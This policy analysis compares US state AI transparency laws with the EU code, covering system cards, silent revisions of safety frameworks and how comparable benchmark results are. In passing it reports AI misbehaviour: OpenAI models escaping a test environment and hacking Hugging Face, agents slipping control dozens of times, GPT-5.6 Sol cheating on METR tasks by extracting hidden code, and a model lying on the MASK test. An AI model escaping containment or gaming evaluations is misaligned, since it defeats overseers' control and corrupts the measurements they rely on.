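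A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model. Each large developer defines "substantially modified" in its own framework, so two companies could make similar changes and only one would have to report. Nothing else requires a developer to revise a published report. If testers find a way around the biology safeguards a week after release, the report can stay as it was, whereas the EU code would require an update if the discovery undermined the case for accepting the risk.

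The states' incident rules fill only part of this gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours to report to their own agencies. But an incident must involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A newly discovered weakness in a safeguard wouldn't qualify by itself. The incident reports are also confidential, and the public will see only anonymised totals.

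### Why a system card is enough

Developers can comply by publishing the required information in a system card or another larger document instead of a separate report. California and Illinois encourage, but don't require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

This provision probably prevents the worst kind of formulaic filing, in which a legal department produces a two-page statutory form while the engineers keep publishing their card separately or stop publishing it. It also leaves little extra work for a developer that already writes a detailed card. But it preserves the differences between the cards. The developer can scatter the four summaries over a document of any length, in any order, and needn't mark which passages answer the statute. Someone comparing six developers on outside testing may have to search six long cards.

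California's legislature wanted reporting to be "standardized", and New York's repeated the word in its findings. Both statutes specify the topics a report must cover, but neither provides a form, so each developer chooses its own tests, units and layout.

Illinois also requires large developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about the model easier to verify. The provision on system cards only excuses developers from publishing the facts and summaries separately, so a card that software can't read would probably not comply. The format requirement could help, but the act doesn't define the format. Software could extract the sentence "the model did not reach any of our thresholds" from every report, and readers still wouldn't know what the thresholds were. A common set of fields, such as the name of the test, the number of attempts and the score,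 would be much more useful.

New York's act sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional requirements for reporting and publication. The office could, in principle, ask every large developer for the same table of results. The office and the agency in Illinois will also each publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so readers will at least know which companies must publish the longer report. California's law doesn't provide for such a list.

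### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A statement such as "We removed the names of two pathogens for public safety" would meet the description requirement without revealing the names.

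The redaction rule matters more for frameworks than for transparency reports. A report needs only summaries, so a developer can leave out awkward details when drafting it and then have no redactions to explain. An honest developer that publishes a detailed page with three redactions may look more secretive than one that publishes a vague paragraph.

The ban on false statements is the main legal check on the reports' content. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to transparency reports, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews too.

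An exception protects statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless but has barely tested it might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness condition. A developer that tested carefully but missed a capability nobody knew how to elicit would probably meet both.

An investigator who obtains the test records can easily show that a reported figure is false. If the developer reports only an "acceptable" risk, the investigator has to prove that no reasonable company would have used the word, which may encourage vague wording. Omitted tests are the hardest to challenge. A developer that lists five reassuring tests and omits the sixth may have misled its readers, but it would have made fewer statements that anyone could challenge if it had given no individual results.

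Most readers can't see the test records, so evidence of a false statement may have to come from inside the company. California and Illinois prohibit developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the state's attorney general. New York's act has no such protection.

### Confidential summaries of internal risks

The states collect some information that the public never sees. Large developers must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, such as the risk that a model evades oversight while helping write code for its successor. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois.

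By default, developers must send a summary every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule in writing. In New York the office must agree to the change, and Illinois's wording is similar but less clear. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that has made no assessment seems to have nothing to send. However, the framework must describe how the company assesses such risks, and a large developer that ignores its own framework can be penalized.

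California exempts the summaries from its public records law and directs the office to limit access to staff who need to know, so outsiders won't be able to judge whether the summaries are specific or formulaic. The officials who receive them could judge, but the laws don't list required contents for them to enforce. A summary of internal risks could be as thin as the 30 words above, and fewer people would be able to read it and object.

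### How the three laws compare with the EU code

In California, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report or makes a prohibited statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

These penalties are small for the companies. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The EU fine is for breaching the Act, not the code, which is voluntary.

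| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Apparently 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Reader | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where necessary |
| Detail | Seven facts, plus four summaries from large developers | Same as California | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries | Evaluation results, methods, random samples and a justification for accepting the risk |
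| Deadline | At or before deployment | At or before deployment | At or before deployment | At release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update duty | New report for a substantially modified model | Same as California | Same as California | When the justification weakens, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

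The state laws are stronger than the EU's rules on publication and the deadline, but weaker on everything that would let a reader test a developer's claims. A company subject to both could write one detailed system card for both purposes, or give the AI Office the evidence and the American public only the four summaries. Illinois adds an annual audit by an outside firm, which will cover compliance with the reporting duties from 2028.

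### Federal pre-emption

Congress could still replace these duties by passing a law that overrides ("pre-empts") the states' laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), published on 2 December, describes states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

The Trump administration has tried other ways to stop state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these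 measures is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. No court had settled the question by late November.

The administration has also opposed frontier AI laws before they pass. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

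Congress has moved from debating whether to stop state AI laws to debating which ones to keep. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have frozen for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. In exchange, federal law would have required large developers to disclose which risks they assessed, the results and their response before releasing a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The penalty would have been up to $1 million per violation per day. The Institute for Law & AI judged the draft's transparency requirements similar to those of California and New York.

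Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, uses the states' threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Section 9(b) of the act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office used the word "federalized" for the bill's effect on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

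The bill's prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version, which would pre-empt only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. It would also add disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November. To become law, the bill would need either two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which the Democrats don't have on their own, or the signature of a president whose administration wants to override state laws.

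If Congress instead adopted something like the June draft, the reports might change little, because the draft requires nearly the same contents as California's law. The bigger change would be losing New York's power to ask for more and Illinois' machine-readable summaries. Both could survive under a federal minimum standard if they counted as "more protective", but it's still unclear who would decide that.

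Illinois might lose its reports even if federal law doesn't pre-empt its act. The act lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard designated by the state's agency. The standard must have equivalent rules on incidents and audits and address catastrophic risk equivalently, but the conditions for designation don't include a public report. California and New York accept a federal substitute only for their incident rules.

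## What have developers published since the duties began, and when?

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's reporting duty took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model with a system card. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that day, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has the same date. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came with a 212-page card, while OpenAI offered far fewer words and benchmarks.

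The table adds four other models from 2026. A blank cell means "unknown", not that the developer published nothing.

| Developer and model | Released | Safety report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 5 February | At least 29 pages |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 5 February | 212 pages |
| Google, updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February | Google relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro | |
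| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 19 February | With the release | |
| Anthropic, Mythos | | Test results before release | |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | By 25 July | | |

None of the three cards with a known date was late, but three cards are a small sample, and the table has no entries for xAI, Meta or Mistral. The law may also not be the reason the cards were on time. OpenAI's February card refers to earlier ones from April, July, August and November 2025, so the company was already publishing them regularly before it had to.

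xAI was much less punctual when reporting was voluntary. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that the company's first draft of a safety framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had accepted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and often accuses them of breaking them.

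### When does an update need a new report?

It is harder to say whether Google published on time for Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The version that Google released on 12 February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations, and that these had shown the launch to be safe.

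About a week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a model can also score much higher when it has more time to compute. If Gallagher is right, the public used the new model for a week before Google published a report on it, so the card was a week late. On Google's account, it may not have owed a new card, though it still hasn't published the results of its further evaluations. Outsiders can't settle this by comparing dates, and SB 53 doesn't help much because each large developer defines for itself when it has "substantially modified" a model.

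### Models that nobody outside the company can use

A report published on release day can still be too late, because a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had just come out, but the other was still unreleased. The state laws require a transparency report only on deployment, so OpenAI didn't yet have to publish one for the second model.

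Developers sometimes publish earlier than they must. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development, so it was already in use inside the company when the public learned of these results.

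Charnock and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information developers should disclose about such internal use. They suggest details a developer could report, such as how long its models usually work without human steering and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They would let companies give the public a summary and send sensitive details to regulators.

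### Two OpenAI cards compared

Developers write new cards partly by copying old ones. One example is how OpenAI describes the risk of letting its Codex coding agents use the internet. OpenAI covered this risk in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and again in the card for GPT-5.3-Codex three months later. (It released GPT-5.2-Codex in between.)

Both cards contain nearly the same 124-word passage, which explains why an agent might need internet access, how users can allow or block particular sites, and the risks, including leaked passwords and "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Only one word differs. OpenAI wrote in November that it "enabled" users to choose the sites, and in February that it "enable[s]" them. The two versions have a cosine similarity of about 0.997, and both score zero on the specificity measure that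 Hope and colleagues use.

The passage is still useful to somebody who has never used Codex, because it explains a setting that the user controls. A reader of both cards learns only that the control hasn't changed. The passage doesn't report how often prompt injection succeeds, which a security officer would want to know and which could have changed between November and February.

OpenAI's discussion of cyberattacks in the February card is much more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model that the company treats as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI writes that it has no definitive evidence that the model can do this but can't rule it out.

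OpenAI bases this judgement on three tests: professional hacking competitions, a set of real flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex is its first model to pass the thresholds on all three. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the competitions and scored 90% on the web flaws, up from 87%. OpenAI had judged the older model too inconsistent to count as High. Many of the card's sentences are familiar, but a difference of a few points accompanied a change in how the company classified the danger.

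OpenAI also describes the limits of each test too specifically for a competitor to simply copy. It ran only 34 of the 40 web challenges because of technical problems. Its simulated network had no active defenders, and it was tidier than a real one, which makes attacks easier. OpenAI also discloses that it has added scenarios to the network test in several recent cards, so passes in February and November aren't quite equivalent.

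The biology results show how a short explanation can prevent a misreading. GPT-5.2-Thinking seems to do worse than related models on a test of laboratory know-how, but OpenAI explains that its refusal rate was 30%, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counts these refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

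These results are much more detailed than the short summaries that California requires. The role of outsiders is less clear. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped write the laboratory test, and the nonprofit SecureBio supplied 350 virology questions, but that doesn't mean either ran a test independently. In the introduction, OpenAI cites its own Preparedness Framework but no law. Even so, SB 53 was soon central to a dispute about the card.

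### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Within days of the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had classified the model as High without using these safeguards. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so failing to do so would violate the law.

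OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when High cyber risk comes with "long-range autonomy", the ability of a model to operate on its own for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the system card. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in the company's tests and that its internal experts agreed.

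This defence holds only if OpenAI both read its framework correctly and judged the model correctly. Several outsiders disagreed with its reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Even if OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning, it could have amended the framework before the release. Instead, it put the explanation in one model's card, on page 29 by Gallagher's account.

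OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the first paragraph of its own card, OpenAI advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks", and it later credits a memory-management technique with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". These phrases add to the doubt, but they don't prove OpenAI wrong, because a model can work on a long task while a user watches and corrects it. To decide, a reader would need the results of the autonomy tests and some idea of what would have counted as failing them.

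The card did allow outsiders to make the accusation, because OpenAI had published its own interpretation of the rule and the model's classification, and critics could compare both with the framework. They could not check whether the safeguards were needed.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute returned in July after the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack is strong evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

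In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the July attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit centers on the attack, which Bonta calls the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

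The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws as its legal grounds on the front page, not SB 53, but some of its accusations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted, high-level descriptions of some incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

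An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the state's claims. The February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex has no publicly known outcome.

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework therefore remains untested. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. If a company can interpret an ambiguous framework in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the framework will be hard to enforce, however often the company reports on it.

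### How often do frameworks change without notice?

OpenAI at least announced its interpretation. Companies also rewrite their frameworks, so a reader who misses a change may misunderstand the next report. For example, "the model did not reach our threshold" means something different after the developer moves the threshold.

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this rewriting companies disclose. He collected every public version of the safety frameworks of 12 developers. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions sentence by sentence, tracing 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". A change is "material" if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers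 it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

For each material change, Zhu then looked at the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether a reader who saw nothing else would learn of the change. He sorted the changes into three groups:

| Change | The company's account | Group |
|---|---|---|
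| For models at its high-risk threshold, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" | Meta's changelog includes the change | Announced |
| Microsoft moved its regular discussion of improvements from every six months to every twelve | Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI dropped a promise to continue giving researchers and governments access to models, leaving only an optional clause on outside evaluation | No mention | Silent |

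The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

$$\text{SRR}_{\text{strict}}=\frac{S+P}{M}\qquad\qquad\text{SRR}_{\text{lenient}}=\frac{S}{M}$$

$M$ is the number of material changes, $S$ the number of silent ones and $P$ the number of partially announced ones. A change that the company only vaguely hinted at counts as silent in the strict rate but not in the lenient rate.

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 (about a third) were partially announced, meaning the company told readers roughly where to look but not what they would find. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30% (118/392).

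xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so no rate can be calculated for them. One of them removed a numerical limit. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Critics could see the conflict because the limit and the score were both numbers. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each systemic risk, which is too vague for anyone to show that a score of 71.9% violates it.

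Long accounts of revisions were not necessarily informative. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its largest revision, in February 2026, and explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally, but 67% of the changes were silent on the strict standard. Google DeepMind used 358 words to describe its revision two months later, and 48% of the changes were silent, the lowest rate among the eight revisions. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, although eight revisions are too few to firmly establish the pattern.

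### Weaker commitments

Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 traced changes (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In one of its thresholds for dangerous progress in AI research, DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", and DeepMind described its capability definitions as sharpened in its announcement.

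The 75% figure is the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them, not a measure of how much weaker the frameworks became overall. Zhu excluded 173 new commitments because they had no earlier version to compare. Including them would lower the share to about 48%. He also counted a change as weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

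Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about weakenings. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything. The employees who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added.

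SB 53 doesn't seem to have reduced silence about changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse. The law requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but the company can justify the revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

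### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other human independently coded the changes. A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the first sorting from a written set of rules, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. He then had Claude models repeat the work to check for agreement. They agreed closely on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced them. Two newer Claude models scored about 0.6 against his final labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Anthropic is also one of the companies under study, and its two traced revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that Claude favoured Anthropic, but coding by people or models with no connection to the company would be more convincing.

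When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Most disagreements were about how much credit to give a vague mention, which gets none under the strict rate. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Without a similar study of other documents, such as bank policies, no one knows whether 64% is unusually high.

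Zhu studied only frameworks and excluded system cards because they describe a model at one moment. His 64% is therefore not an estimate of how much developers leave out of their safety reports. It is relevant to those reports only indirectly, because they refer to the frameworks' thresholds.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require companies to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The EU code already requires a changelog for framework updates, but a company can satisfy this with a general description of how and why the framework has changed. The AI Office receives each new version, so it could compare the texts and calculate the rate itself without a new law.

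A company could meet much of the proposed duty by publishing a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven framework revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Anthropic's written summaries of the same revision omitted one of these changes and mentioned another without indicating the direction of the change.

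Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. In that revision, six of the 15 marked passages were merely editorial. Readers also need access to the earlier text. Anthropic maintains a changelog for the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them. Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. A duty that applied only to numbered versions would not have covered that change.

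## Can one developer's report be compared with another's?

Zhu could compare two versions of a company's framework because both described the same commitments. Comparing two companies' safety reports is harder. If one developer reports 60% on a hacking test and another reports 45%, readers can conclude that the first model is better at hacking only if both developers defined the risk the same way and used the same test, conditions and scoring rule. The conditions include the tools the model could use, how hard the testers worked to elicit its abilities, and whether its safeguards were on.

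A shared list of headings, such as the one in the EU code, does not make developers' reports comparable. Even two scores for the same model on the same tasks can differ widely.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. METR used software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were over 100, each taking a person from a few minutes to a day.

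Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others it submitted work in progress rigged to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model on the same testing setup, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

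| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Under the usual rule, Transformer puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol would seem to be far ahead if its cheating counted as success, but a fair ranking would have to treat Mythos's cheating the same way.

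Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which made the confidence interval very wide. The usual rule also works only when testers notice the cheating, so a model that cheats more discreetly gets a higher score.

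Using the same rule wouldn't be enough to make two laboratories' results comparable. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories that worded their instructions differently might get different results from the same model.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. A safety report that gave only "11.3 hours" would be specific and accurate, but it would omit most of what METR learned about the measurement.

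### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software around a model, called a harness, can affect test results as much as the scoring rule does. The harness passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its own earlier work the model can see.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. It shows the effect of the harness unusually clearly, though it doesn't measure danger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which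 controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. The runs used different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap, because Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

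OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced a score of 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two models had used different harnesses. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but it is far below 99.9%.

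OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends these settings to anyone comparing models because its own products use them. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is reasonable because customers use the product, not the bare model.

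ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness shows how models from different companies perform through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's best support. It will publish both results, clearly labelled. The adapter result often matters more in a safety report because an attacker will use whatever works, but a reader who wants to rank two developers' models also needs the Standard result.

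Comparisons with people have the same problem. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be right, because the first figure measures whether people can finish the games and the second measures how efficiently the average tester played. A developer could make its model look weaker or stronger by choosing which figure to use as the "human baseline".

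### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

Many readers will skip the test scores and look for the danger level that a developer assigns to its model, but these levels are even harder to compare. OpenAI uses High for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical for models that could introduce unprecedented new ones, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's system cards use CB-1 and CB-2, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. The corresponding thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are for "non-novel" and "novel" weapons.

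OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry looks similar to CB-1. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the EU code, describes Tier 2 in the same words that AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes for High. Tier 3 appears to correspond to Critical.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High, or Tier 2: meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
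| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | None stated |
| Upper level | Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment | CB-2: lets a well-resourced team develop and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| Point of comparison | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

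A model that can teach a novice to make a known toxin but can't help spread it could be rated High by OpenAI and still fall short of Anthropic's CB-1, because that definition includes deployment. A model that could run laboratory equipment by itself and produce a known, regulated pathogen would meet OpenAI's Tier 3 but not CB-2, which requires a novel weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

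A threshold is also easier to cross when the baseline is 2021 rather than 2023. A model that adds nothing to what people could do with the chatbots of 2023 might still add a lot to what they could do with the tools of 2021.

Readers also need to know which category of risk a level refers to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designates Astra as the company's first Critical model, and that designation is for cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2, a threshold for weapons risk. These levels cover different risks, so a reader can't infer from them that Astra is the more dangerous model.

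Developers also need different amounts of evidence before they assign a level. OpenAI can assign one simply because it can't rule it out, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on expert judgement, according to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong. The reviewers agree with the finding but note that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

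They also suspect weak elicitation in an automated test in which the model analyses and designs RNA sequences. They estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources Mythos had, and they ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing time. A reader could then compare the result with another developer's at the same computing budget, which a single score at one budget doesn't allow.

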